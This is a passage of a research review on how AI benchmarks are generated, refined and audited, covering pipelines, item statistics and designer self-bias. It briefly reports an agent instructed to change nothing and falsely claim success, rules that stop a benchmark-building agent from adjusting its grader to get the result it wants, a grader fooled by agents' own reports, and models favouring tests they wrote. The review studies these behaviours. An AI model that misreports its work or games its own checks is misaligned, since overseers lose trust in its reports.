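Reusing annotated data saves labour but carries over its weaknesses. The photographs and labels are public, so contamination through the source material remains possible, and a model that has memorised the label can skip the visual part of the question. The grounding agent also has instructions to treat the original annotations as trusted facts, so a mislabelled photograph can lead to a wrong reference answer unless a later review catches it. Because the BenchHarness code is public too, a model developer could generate practice items from the same pool.

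BenchHarness can also refine a benchmark after a model has taken it. A guidance agent first checks that the answers marked wrong really are wrong, then compares the questions the model missed with similar ones it got right. It uses this comparison to write advice on what makes a question difficult, and the executor builds a new set of items from the source samples. Fourteen of the 16 benchmarks went through one or two such rounds, with Qwen3.8-27B as the feedback model for images and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash for audio. General advice influences the benchmark less than ArenaBencher's method of picking the questions that models fail, but it still aims the benchmark at one model's weaknesses.

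Research on a simpler filter suggests what to expect. In this filter, a panel of models keeps only the questions that fewer than half of its members answer correctly. One member's answer matters only when the others are exactly at the threshold. The panel then keeps the question if that member gets it wrong and drops it if the member gets it right, so taking part can never raise a model's own score. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) proves this and measures the penalty. With random panels of eight, a model's own vote lowered its score by about 4.1 points on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench and 6.5 points on MMLU. With 96 members, the BigCodeBench penalty fell to 0.4 points.

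When half of an eight-model panel came from one model line, the effect extended to models in that line that had not voted, which lost about 0.7 points. An earlier study, *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), filtered test sets against single models and found that this never improved the rank of the model used as the filter.

BenchHarness does not filter by votes, so these figures don't transfer directly. Its feedback models also did fairly well. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 64% on the image benchmarks, compared with 57% and 58% for two older Qwen models of the same size, and Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash came first among the five audio models. But refinement could still have lowered their scores by several points. The ablation study compares item quality with and without refinement but doesn't compare the models' scores, so the size of any penalty is unknown.

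### Testing whether the items run

A system that builds software benchmarks can check each item by running it, which BenchHarness cannot do. *BenchMeUp* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2026) starts from a written specification, which averages about 1,300 words. A language model turns the specification's vague terms into rules, so "popular" projects become those with at least 100 stars on GitHub. Search agents look for suitable bugs or programs, and construction agents build an item from each. The system then reruns every script in a fresh container, because an item may depend on files left over from the agent's earlier attempts.

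Of the 198 items that BenchMeUp completed, 108 failed in a fresh container at least once and needed repair. Search and construction took 36 minutes and cost $0.79 per item on average. When Bouzenia and Pradel checked every item against its source and the specification, 180 of the 198 met all their criteria. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, given the same specifications, produced 200 items, of which only 10 met them all.

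A manual check of 40 items found three that were still invalid, two of them because an agent had written its own problem description instead of using the original bug report. In six items, the command that decides whether a submission is correct missed special cases. For example, it could accept a patch that only marked the failing test as skipped.

### Benchmark Factory's acceptance rules

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, November 2026) describes Meta's system for testing coding agents on the company's own software. The system selects code changes that developers have already merged, gives an agent the title and summary of each change, and has it work on the code as it was before the change. For the five benchmarks in the study, GPT-5.5 compares the agent's patch with the real one and scores it from 0 to 100. The patch passes if its score reaches a set threshold.

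The private code is unlikely to be in the training data of public models, but nobody has checked each task by hand. The system therefore runs several models whose relative strength it takes as known. Claude Opus 4.7 was in the top tier, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 shared the middle tier, and Opus 4.5 was at the bottom. If *r* is the share of tasks that a model passes, a benchmark must meet two conditions, which the paper calls quality anchors:

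- **Ordering:** *r*(stronger) − *r*(weaker) ≥ 0.05 for every pair of models in different tiers.
- **Difficulty:** 0.10 ≤ *r* ≤ 0.85 for every model.

The first condition covers five pairs, because the two middle models can finish in either order. The second ensures that the tasks are neither too hard nor too easy to distinguish the models. If a candidate benchmark fails, the agent studies the results and tries to repair it. The permitted repairs have a fixed order, starting with those that give the agent the least opportunity to fit the benchmark to the panel:

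1. Rewrite the query that selects code changes.
2. Change how the prompt presents the tasks.
3. Fix faults in the pipeline.
4. Remove defective tasks, and add the reason to the query as a general rule.
5. Move the pass threshold.

The agent may not change the grader or the expected order to make a candidate pass. Changing either requires evidence from outside the candidate, such as a check that runs the code. Otherwise the agent could adjust the measurement until it produced the desired result. About 20% of the tasks also form a holdout. The agent sees the holdout results, but they don't determine acceptance or trigger a repair. The system gives up on a candidate after five rounds, and a person reviews every acceptance.

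Several of these rules came from a mistake with the first group of developers, cohort C1. Opus 4.5 scored 0% because the configured model name was invalid. The agent interpreted this as low ability and lowered the pass threshold from 80 to 60. The system accepted the resulting benchmark even though three models' pass rates were within 1.2 points of each other, and the team later retracted it. The agent must now check that the runs worked before it interprets a score.

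### How cohort C2 passed

Cohort C2 is an example of an ordinary repair. In the first round, Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the 96 main tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%, which was too small a gap. The agent rewrote the query to select larger changes, covering three to six files and at least 50 lines. This replaced 81 of the 96 tasks. In the next round, Opus 4.7 passed 67%, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each passed 59%, and Opus 4.5 passed 35%. The gap between Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 was now eight points, and the benchmark met both conditions.

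Larger changes may well separate strong models from weaker ones, but the improvement could be partly luck. Shahidi and colleagues report a p-value of 0.66 for the original two-point gap, which implies a standard error of nearly five points. If the true gap had stayed at two points, a new draw of 96 tasks would have shown a gap of five or more about a quarter of the time. The holdout supports the ordering, with pass rates of 86% for Opus 4.7, 68% for both middle models and 35% for Opus 4.5. But it has at most 24 tasks, so the gap between Opus 4.7 and the middle models comes from only about four of them.

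The repair also changed what the benchmark covers. Developers in C2 presumably make many small changes, which the new query excludes. The benchmark may now rank models better on larger jobs, but it is less representative of the team's everyday work.

### Tests beyond the original panel

Shahidi and colleagues tested whether the accepted benchmarks worked more generally by freezing them, drawing new tasks for all five cohorts, and comparing configurations that had not been used in construction. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a difference of 5.3 points (95% interval 1.6 to 8.9). Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort, a difference of 6.2 points (2.2 to 10.2). The configuration expected to be stronger scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons within cohorts.

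The effort result is more convincing than the GPT comparison. GPT-5.5 was also the grader and might have scored its own patches more favourably than those of GPT-5.4, but that bias would not explain a difference between effort settings of Opus 4.7. Part of the gap between the GPT models also came from runs that produced no patch, which count as failures. On tasks where both models produced a patch, the gap was 3.9 points.

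Three engineers reviewed a random sample of 30 tasks. They rated 15 as good, 9 as acceptable and 6 as poor, and four of the poor ones had unclear or incomplete descriptions. Of 58 grader verdicts, they judged 40 correct, 13 arguable and 5 wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed a patch because it lacked details that appeared in the real change but not in the description. OpenAI's audits found the same fault in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The ordering rule is unlikely to catch this fault, because a missing detail can lower every model's score by a similar amount. Each task had only one rater, and the raters could see the models' names and the grader's reasoning, which may have made them more likely to agree with the grader.

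The team also broke the benchmark on purpose to see whether the rules would reject it. One test used tasks made from trivial changes. For the others, the team rescored the same patches on 51 or 52 new C2 tasks with a faulty grader or threshold. The pass rates below are for the top model, the two middle models and the bottom model.

| Setup | Pass rates | Pairs in the expected order by mean score | Failed condition |
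|---|---|---|---|
| Real grader | 73% / 65%, 71% / 64% | 5 of 5 | Ordering |
| Only trivial code changes | 95% / 91%, 93% / 91% | 4 of 5 | Both |
| Reference patches swapped between tasks | 0% for all | 0 of 5 | Both |
| Grader reads only the agent's own report | 96% / 94%, 96% / 90% | 5 of 5 | Difficulty |
| Grader never sees the reference patch | 100% / 98%, 100% / 90% | 5 of 5 | Difficulty |
| Score based only on length | 65% / 54%, 58% / 54% | 3 of 5 | Ordering |
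| Pass threshold lowered to 10 | 100% / 98%, 98% / 98% | 5 of 5 | Difficulty |

Every broken version failed the rules, but so did the real grader, which missed the five-point margin on two of the five pairs. Shahidi and colleagues attribute this to the small sample and normally send such cases to a person. They had also chosen a more lenient rule before rescoring, which the real grader passed and every broken version still failed.

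The grader that read only the agent's own report never looked at the code, yet its mean scores put all five pairs in the expected order, perhaps because stronger models also write more convincing reports. It failed only because nearly everything passed, and it would have met both conditions at a threshold of 94. The accepted benchmarks used thresholds between 60 and 80, and the rule of changing the threshold last makes an increase to 94 less likely.

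### The circularity objection

If a benchmark is accepted only when it ranks Opus 4.7 above Sonnet 4.6, its results cannot be evidence that Opus 4.7 is better. If the first set of tasks had ranked Sonnet 4.6 higher, the system would have rewritten the query or rejected the candidate. Li classifies the general practice of scoring models on items chosen with those models' outputs as *circular analysis*, a statistical term for using the same data to select a sample and to test a claim about it.

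Like Benchmark Factory, *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) treats an expected ranking as a sign of quality. It reports that small models beat leading ones on fewer than 0.1% of its generated items, and takes this as an upper limit on systematic errors in the reference answers. This inference fails if strong models share the designer model's mistakes, as does the argument that BenchMaker's errors need not change a ranking.

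Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe their conditions as necessary but not sufficient. Their main reply is the test on GPT models and reasoning effort, since the system could not have adjusted the tasks to results it never saw. They add that the rules apply only to overall pass rates, so the benchmark can keep tasks on which a weaker model wins. Models of similar strength share a tier, and the team will change the tiers if outside evidence requires it. In C1, Sonnet 4.6 did at least as well as Opus 4.6 under three graders and a check that ran the code, so the team put them in the same tier.

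To test whether chance could produce the expected order, they shuffled the results of four runs within each task, so that no run was truly better than another. In simulations, at most 0.22% of single draws passed the ordering and difficulty rules, and at most 1.4% of candidates passed within five draws. Luck is therefore unlikely to have created an entire ranking. The simulations are less informative about cases like C2, where the models probably did differ and the system only had to widen one narrow gap.

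The tests on new configurations answer a large part of the objection. They show that the ranking also holds for another company's models and for a setting that the system had not varied. But they count a result as a success if it fits the expectation that newer models are better and more effort doesn't hurt. A grader that read only the agents' reports might have passed these tests too. A check that doesn't depend on any ranking gives better evidence that the real grader responds to the code. On 142 tasks, the grader passed the real patch every time and never passed a patch that added only a comment or belonged to another task. It passed patches with only the first half of the changed files between 8% and 28% of the time.

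The objection still applies to the panel itself. Selection probably exaggerates the gaps between the panel's models, and a correct but unexpected ranking would look like a defect. In cohort C5, the first candidate repeatedly ranked the bottom model above one in the middle tier. The evidence for this was weak (p = 0.049), and the candidate covered only five projects because of technical limits. The system rejected the candidate. By the time a new one passed, the team had removed the bottom model from the panel, so nobody learned whether the reversal was real.

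The benchmarks are therefore more useful for comparing things that were not part of the panel. In one demonstration, the team tested two add-on instructions for Opus 4.8 on a 40-task benchmark. One made the agent narrate its work in Early Modern English, and the pass rate fell from 76% to 66%, which could be chance. The other made it change nothing and claim success, and the pass rate fell to zero. The ordering rule had not determined either result. *EvalBuilder* (2026), which has an agent build a small benchmark to reproduce a known ranking, likewise checks the result on models the agent did not use. For any benchmark filtered by model outputs, Li recommends naming the panel and its selection rule, and reporting panel members' scores separately from other models' scores.

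### What human instructions changed

The agent in Meta's AutoBenchmark tries to make a benchmark that is hard for current models, rather than looking for an expected order. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues used it in October 2026 to study how much human direction such an agent needs. The benchmarks test AI research agents, and each has ten tasks.

The agent, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, first decides what to measure and writes the tasks, graders and reference solutions. Each reference solution must score at least 0.9 out of 1 before Muse Spark 1.1 and a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, try to solve the task. Low scores can mean that a task is impossible rather than hard, so five model judges assess whether the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, has correct answers, could be solved by a stronger agent, is useful, and is sound overall. After each of ten rounds, the agent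 continues from the hardest version that all five judges have accepted.

The judges found faults that the scores could not show. In one version, the files given to the models contained the answers, which made the tasks look too easy. In another, the agent had cited a textbook chapter but saved only the home page of the school that hosted it. One version of a benchmark had an average score of 47.4, which would have made it the hardest so far, but a judge decided that its tasks were not feasible. The agent went back to an earlier version and later produced a set that passed every check, with an average score of 43.5.

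Li, Jin and colleagues varied how much people helped the agent. In the first setting, the agent chose everything itself. In the second, a person described the goal in one sentence. In the third, a person wrote a detailed specification and selected the source material. Rebuttal Bench, for example, asks whether an author's reply to a reviewer resolves the criticism. The table gives average scores out of 100 on the selected version, so a lower score means a harder benchmark. The agent never received the results for Claude Opus 5 or Nvidia's Nemotron.

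| Benchmark and human input | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own choice, no input | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| Rebuttal Bench, one sentence | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Rebuttal Bench, detailed specification and sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The detailed instructions made Rebuttal Bench much harder, including for the two models outside the loop. They had less effect on Graveyard Bench, which tests whether models propose research ideas that have already failed. Opus 5's score there fell from 90.7 to 84.4, a small drop for a benchmark of only ten tasks.

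Help given partway through a run also made a difference. In SilentTrain Bench, models must fix bugs that make AI training worse without causing an error. After five rounds, Muse Spark 1.1 still scored above 92. The team then split the run into two copies. One continued without help. The team told the other to give the solver a job that takes several hours, use complete source files instead of excerpts, and grade how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark scored 64.2 and Nemotron 48.8 on the aided version, compared with 88.1 and 83.8 on the unaided one. Both copies had the same history up to the split, so this is the cleanest comparison in the study, although it is only one pair of runs.

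The other results are harder to interpret. The setting without human input was a single run in which the agent chose a different subject, which may explain part of the difference. The detailed setting added both a specification and selected sources, so it is unclear which helped more. Muse Spark 1.1 wrote the tasks, attempted them, graded the answers and judged the benchmark's quality, so it may have missed its own mistakes.

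One published task shows why difficulty and model review are not enough. According to the paper, a model tested on Graveyard Bench gets a neutral research goal, isn't told which idea failed, and must propose ten new hypotheses. The printed task instead names the idea, giving farming households lockable pesticide boxes to prevent self-poisoning. It also includes the trial in which the boxes did not work, and the model must judge whether the evidence refutes the idea. This is a problem of *construct validity*, the degree to which a score reflects the ability the benchmark claims to measure. A model could do well by reading the trial report carefully and still propose failed ideas when it has to think of its own.

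## Checking that generated items and rankings are valid

The pesticide-box task from Graveyard Bench may have a correct reference answer and still test the wrong ability. Checking a generated benchmark therefore means asking whether each item can be answered from the information given and has a correct reference answer, whether it separates stronger models from weaker ones, and whether the whole set measures the ability it names. A benchmark can pass one check and fail another. "What is 2 + 2?" has a correct answer but separates no current models, and a set of algebra problems with correct answers would be a poor test of medical knowledge even if it ranked models well. Whether items separate models is the easiest question to study, because it requires only a table of which models got which items right. Researchers also use such tables to look for wrong reference answers.

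### Finding a wrong reference answer in a table of results

This made-up table shows how six models did on five multiple-choice items. A 1 means the model's answer matched the reference answer. The reference answer to item 5 is B, but the correct answer is C.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 (option chosen) | Score on items 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 (C) | 4 |
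| Model 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (C) | 3 |
| Model 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (C) | 3 |
| Model 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 (B) | 2 |
| Model 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (A) | 1 |
| Model 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (B) | 0 |

The simplest measure of an item's *difficulty* is *p*, the share of models that get it right, so a low value means a hard item. Here *p* is 0.17 for item 4 and 0.33 for item 5. Item 4 looks more suspicious than item 5 on difficulty alone.

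Discrimination is more revealing. A common measure is the *point-biserial correlation* between the result on one item and the score on all the others:

*r* = ((*m*₁ − *m*₀) / *s*) × √(*p*(1 − *p*))

Here *m*₁ is the average score on the other items among models that got this one right, *m*₀ is the average among models that missed it, and *s* is the standard deviation of those scores. For item 5, *m*₁ is 1, *m*₀ is 2.75 and *s* is 1.34, which gives a correlation of −0.61. The three models that did best on the other items all missed this one and chose C. Item 4 is harder, but its correlation is +0.32. If the developer changes the reference answer of item 5 to C, the item's correlation becomes +0.87. The ranking also changes, because Models 2, 3 and 4 had tied on three points, but now Models 2 and 3 have four and Model 4 has two.

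*Item response theory* estimates model ability and item difficulty together on one scale. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers an item correctly is:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The model's ability is *θ*. The item's difficulty, *b*, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and its discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.5, the chance is 50% for a model with an ability of 0.5, 88% for one at 1.5, and 12% for one at −0.5. An item with *a* near zero barely separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is negative, the chance falls as ability rises, as it does for item 5 with the wrong reference answer.

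Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* that if a model's average score captures everything a benchmark reveals about its ability, every item must correlate positively with the total score. A negative correlation therefore points to a faulty item or to a benchmark that mixes abilities. In a test that is mostly algebra, for instance, a sound geometry item could look faulty if the models best at algebra were poor at geometry.

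The team used correlations of this kind to flag suspicious items in nine benchmarks. Experts confirmed that up to 84% of the flagged items were flawed. Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, and no single statistic flagged them all. Revising GSM8K moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place, presumably because the models' scores were so close that a few bad items determined their order.

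### BenchBench and its designer models

*BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies these measures to generated items and compares language models as designers. It starts from four existing benchmarks in computer science, mathematics, medicine and theory of mind (reasoning about what other people know and believe). Versions in English and Chinese, with or without guidance about images, make nine variants in total.

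For each variant, the pipeline extracts a *domain card*, a structured file that lists the topics, typical terms, and rules on language and images. The designer model receives this information, short excerpts from sample questions, and quotas for topics, question formats, five levels of difficulty, and the share of "adversarial" items, which target a likely mistake. The designer writes items in batches, and a program requests more wherever a quota falls short. Six designer models were used for every variant, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast were added for computer science in English.

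An answerer panel of ten models, or twelve for that one variant, then attempts every item. A program grades multiple-choice and numerical answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro grades the rest, about 22% of responses. A separate quality judge sees the question, the reference answer and a few of the panel's answers, and marks items as ambiguous, badly posed or wrongly answered. These checks and simpler format checks cut 16,669 items to 14,893, a loss of 10.7%.

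| Designer model | Items rejected | Average discrimination of the items kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.5% | 0.301 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14.1% | 0.189 |

The published rejection rates don't quite match the item counts. For computer science in English, the totals imply that the checks removed 14% of items, but the highest rate listed for any designer is 10.4%. The ranking of designers varies by subject. Qwen3-Next ranked last overall, but its computer science items in Chinese had the highest discrimination of any designer's.

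Zheng and colleagues report a correlation of −0.62 between a designer's rejection rate and the average discrimination of its remaining items. They conclude that many sets look hard because their items are ambiguous or wrong, which adds noise and makes strong and weak models harder to tell apart. This explanation is plausible, and item 5 in the made-up table is a small example. But the correlation comes from the six designers in the table above, and it shrinks to about −0.15 without GPT-5 mini.

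The other main result is a rank correlation of 0.37 between how well models answer questions and how well they design them. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that designing a test is a distinct skill. That may be true, but at most eight models did both, too few to rule out either a strong relationship or none. The result is a reason to check a strong model's questions rather than trust them, but it doesn't show that a weaker model would design them as well.

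The filter also changed what the benchmark tests, because it removed 18.5% of the adversarial items but only 8.1% of the standard ones, and 19.9% of items at the highest declared difficulty compared with 4.3% at the lowest. Writers make more mistakes on hard questions, so many of these removals may be justified. But a quality judge that can't solve a hard question may also mistake it for a bad one. The remaining items were fairly easy. In the English computer science variant, the panel correctly answered between 85% and 91% of each designer's program-graded items. When nine of ten models get an item right, its discrimination depends on which model missed it.

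Two people audited 150 generated items, 25 from each of the six designers, and both completed their ratings for 146. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five of these (3.4%). The raters agreed on 97.3% of items about whether there was a fatal flaw, but most of that agreement was on items with no flaw. The figures imply that both raters flagged the same item only once. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.32 for fatal flaws, 0.02 for the correctness of the reference answer and −0.88 for ambiguity. The audit suggests that fatally flawed items were uncommon, but it is too small and its ratings too inconsistent to confirm the ranking of designers.

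### Whether models favour their own tests

If models do better on questions they wrote, a generated benchmark could rank its own designer first. BenchBench compares each model family's scores on questions written by its own members with its scores on questions written by other families. In the English computer science variant, GPT models scored 2.6 percentage points higher on their own family's questions, and five other families scored less than two points higher on theirs. Qwen models scored 3.1 points lower on their own family's questions, and Claude scored 9.1 points lower (79.0% versus 88.1%).

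Zheng and colleagues caution that a family may simply write harder questions, and their figures allow a rough check. The whole panel scored about three points lower on Claude's items than on the other designers' items, so difficulty accounts for perhaps a third of Claude's gap. Qwen's items were about four points harder than the rest, enough to explain its whole gap. Claude's score on its own items comes from only 243 answers, so chance may explain some of the rest of its gap. The family gaps were mostly small across the other variants.

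Other studies have found a clearer advantage. *Silencer* (2025) reports that models generally did better on benchmarks they had generated, with an average self-bias of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, translate them into English and grade the translations. On average, each model ranked its own translations first.

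To separate the effect of writing the test from that of grading it, Xu and colleagues measured self-bias as the rank a model gave itself minus the average rank the other two models gave it, so a negative value means the model favoured itself. When an independent program did the grading, self-bias was −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. When each model also graded the translations, the values were −0.26, −0.29 and −0.55. Writing the test therefore gave a model some advantage, which increased when the model also did the grading.

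Xu and colleagues trace part of the advantage to repetitive writing. In Bemba and Aymara, each model tended to repeat its own stock phrases, which it could translate more easily than the other models could. Choosing more varied texts reduced the bias. The team picked less common languages because all three models translate the common ones almost perfectly, which makes bias hard to measure. The effect may therefore be smaller on an English-language test of science or programming.

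In *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), the evidence against designer bias comes from running code. A lead model writes specifications for web services, and several models write solutions. The lead model then writes functional tests and exploits, small attacks that succeed if the code is insecure. The pipeline keeps an exploit only if it works against a vulnerable version of a solution and fails against a patched one. The check isn't fully independent, because the lead model creates the altered version and judges the outcome, but the model's claims must still match what happens when the code runs.

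The team first built 40 scenarios with GPT-5 as the lead model and GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Coder as the solvers. They then built another 40 with different models, using Gemini 3 Pro as the lead model and Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B, Codestral and Grok 4 as the solvers. The team tested fourteen models on both sets. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93 for working code and 0.91 for code that was both working and secure.

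A high rank correlation doesn't rule out bias, because the models ranged so widely in ability, from Qwen2.5 7B to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, that a few extra points would barely change their order. Von Arx and colleagues therefore used a control group of six models that had built neither test. They used the control group's scores to predict a model's score on one test from its score on the other. Neither group of builders did systematically better than predicted on its own test. However, the control group included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two other Claude models. If a test favoured a whole model family, control models from that family would also benefit, and the comparison could miss the bias.

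The two studies disagree less than they seem to. BenchBench compares raw scores, which mix bias with difficulty, while AutoBaxBuilder adjusts for difficulty. BenchBench's largest gap also disadvantages the designer's own family, so it is not simple evidence of favouritism. The type of item probably matters as well. A designer model can write a medical error into a reference answer, and models from the same family that make the same error will gain a point. An error about a web service is more likely to be found when the tests run against several solutions. AutoBaxBuilder also scores every model by running the code it writes, which removes the grader bias that Xu and colleagues found. Its result is encouraging for tests that run code, but it comes from only two lead models and offers little reassurance about written questions with model-written answers.

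### An audit of 20,986 existing items

With results from many models, item response theory can also help find bad items in finished benchmarks. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some items ask for the answer to a question, and others ask which of several responses is best. The audit uses a version of the formula with two more parameters:

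*P* = *c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

The lower limit, *c*, allows for lucky guesses. The upper limit, *d*, is the chance that an extremely strong model matches the reference answer. It should be close to 1 for a sound item and close to 0 for an item with a wrong reference answer, which models should match less often as their ability increases. Land and Bikel fit each item with *d* close to 1 and again with *d* close to 0, and flag it if the second fit explains the results better. They estimate model ability beforehand from items that follow the general ordering, so that bad items don't distort the scale.

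This method flagged 874 items. GPT-5.4 then read the reasons that strong models had given for and against each reference answer and classified the items. It judged 81% of the flagged items to be wrong or too subjective to have a single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% had wrong reference answers. Land and Bikel also manually reviewed all the items with high suspicion scores, except those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that they couldn't judge reliably.

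These figures depend partly on GPT-5.4. The method flags items on which strong models reject the reference answer, and GPT-5.4, also a strong model, may make the same mistakes as the others. Removing its answers from the panel hardly changed which items the method flagged, but that doesn't correct errors it shares with the other models. In the hand review, GPT-5.4 detected many faults accurately but sometimes supported the reference answer when the item was subjective.

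The method also misses many faulty items. If 3% of the roughly 18,300 unflagged items have problems, it missed about 550 and caught about 710. Correcting only the flagged items would therefore leave a large share of the faults in place.

Some faults had passed from one benchmark to another. One question asks for the length of the path travelled by prey falling from a hawk. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but the reference answer became 198.7 metres when MMLU-Pro turned the question into one with ten options. JudgeBench, which tests whether models can tell good responses from bad ones, reused the question with the same error. The response it labels correct gives 198.7 metres and the one it labels incorrect gives 202.7, so both are wrong. Pipelines that build on existing datasets, such as BenchHarness, can inherit errors in the same way.

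Flags are less accurate when the panel is small. With all 114 models, 98% of the top 100 flags were correct, and the figure was about the same with 57 models, but it fell to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven. BenchBench's panel of ten is near the low end of this range, although it uses a different statistic. Many pipelines discard items using even smaller panels.

The choice of models matters as well as the number. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models from weakest to strongest and asked each one every question 20 times. They flagged an item if accuracy fell from the weaker to the stronger models by more than chance would explain. Using Qwen2.5 models, they flagged 3.8% of GSM8K items, compared with 28.1% using a mixed group. On GPQA they flagged between 48% and 58% of items, while Land and Bikel's method flagged six of 165.

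It is unlikely that half of GPQA's items are wrong. GPQA deliberately includes tempting wrong options, and a middling model may fall for one that a weaker model avoids by guessing. Land and Bikel similarly suspect that their six GPQA flags arose because strong models agreed on a plausible wrong option. Hu and colleagues use their flags to guide reviewers and do not claim that every flagged item is defective. A pipeline that automatically deletes flagged items could remove some of the best questions in a difficult benchmark.

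### Damaging benchmarks on purpose

Statistical audits need results from many models, which are expensive to collect when each task is a long conversation in which the model uses tools. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen, 2026) proposes having a judge model read the tasks instead. The paper's tasks simulate customer service for an airline or a shop. Each has a customer's request, a database state and a description of what the agent should do under the company's policy.

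The judge separately scores how well the expected behaviour fits the request and how well it fits the policy, each from 1 to 10. It also identifies which policy rules each request would break. Koren and colleagues use these results to calculate the average number of broken rules per task and the share of rules that at least three tasks challenge.

The team tested whether these measures respond to quality by damaging their own benchmarks. When they swapped the expected behaviours in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of tasks, the score for fit with the request fell at each step. All three policy measures dropped sharply when the team checked airline tasks against the shop's policy and shop tasks against the airline's. This is a good way to test a quality measure because the researchers know exactly what is wrong, but the faults are crude. An airline task that mentions a shop's return policy is much easier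 to notice than a software test that requires an unstated function name.

The team also compared benchmarks written by five models, assuming that stronger models write better ones. BenchBench gives some reason to doubt that assumption, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.2 1B is wide enough to make it reasonable here. The measures put every pair in the expected order for the airline and an average of 92% of pairs for the shop. Separately, one person rated 50 tasks, and the judges' scores had rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.67 with those ratings.

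On the airline tasks of τ³-bench, a human-made benchmark, the two fit scores averaged between 3.5 and 5.3 out of 10, about as low as for benchmarks written by the two smallest Llama models. Koren and colleagues explain that τ³-bench usually gives only the correct final outcome, while stronger designer models spell out every step. The judge therefore marks down short but correct descriptions for leaving out steps. Developers who choose benchmarks by these scores might end up rewarding length.

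### What statistics miss and experts can find

Model results are least useful for finding flawed items when a flaw affects every model in the same way. If every model misses an item, its scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with anything. Land and Bikel had to drop 27 such items before fitting their formula, and then inspected them by hand. They judged that none was a sound but very hard question, because 22 had the wrong reference answer and five had no single best answer. In one item, the reference answer was a one-sentence summary of how to make escargot rather than a full recipe. A developer who selected items for difficulty might have kept all 27.

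A flaw can also lower scores without changing their order. AutoBaxBuilder originally included exploits that tried to exhaust a server's memory, often by sending many requests at once. Expert reviewers objected that a busy server is expected to use more memory, and that protection against such attacks often belongs outside the code the model wrote. Including these exploits lowered the security scores a little but left the overall trend the same, so comparing rankings would not have revealed the problem. The overly specific tests in SWE-bench Verified and the missing details that engineers found in Benchmark Factory can lower scores similarly.

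Discrimination is most misleading when strong models share a mistake. In the made-up table, changing the reference answer of item 5 to C gave the item its highest possible discrimination, a correlation of +0.87. If C were a common misconception that the three best models had learned, the item would look just as good. Neither an answerer panel nor a quality judge that makes the same mistake can reveal this, so someone has to check the answer against a source, a calculation or a working program.

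Statistics also can't establish construct validity. Models that are good at one task tend to be good at many others, so a set of items can have high discrimination and produce a sensible ranking while measuring something other than the intended ability. Filtering items by discrimination may make this worse. If a medical benchmark contains mostly recall questions and a few that need careful diagnosis, the diagnostic items may correlate poorly with the total score, and a strict filter would remove them.

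BenchBench's domain cards and quotas address part of the problem, because they make the designer cover every listed topic. But the cards inherit any gaps in the benchmarks the pipeline extracted them from, and a question can fit a topic without requiring the intended skill. Handmade benchmarks have this problem too. Koren and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks that found widespread problems with construct validity, including in popular ones.

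Experts can judge whether a task is realistic, its instructions are clear and its tests cover enough. Four reviewers examined 12 of AutoBaxBuilder's scenarios, six entirely generated and six with generated tests for existing specifications. They judged about 98% of the functional tests to be correctly written and 97% of the exploits to be sound. They gave lower ratings on questions that running the code can't settle. In only 79% of ratings did they consider the generated specifications unambiguous, and in 71% they thought an exploit would catch most versions of its vulnerability. Three of the reviewers were co-authors of the paper, which may have raised the ratings.

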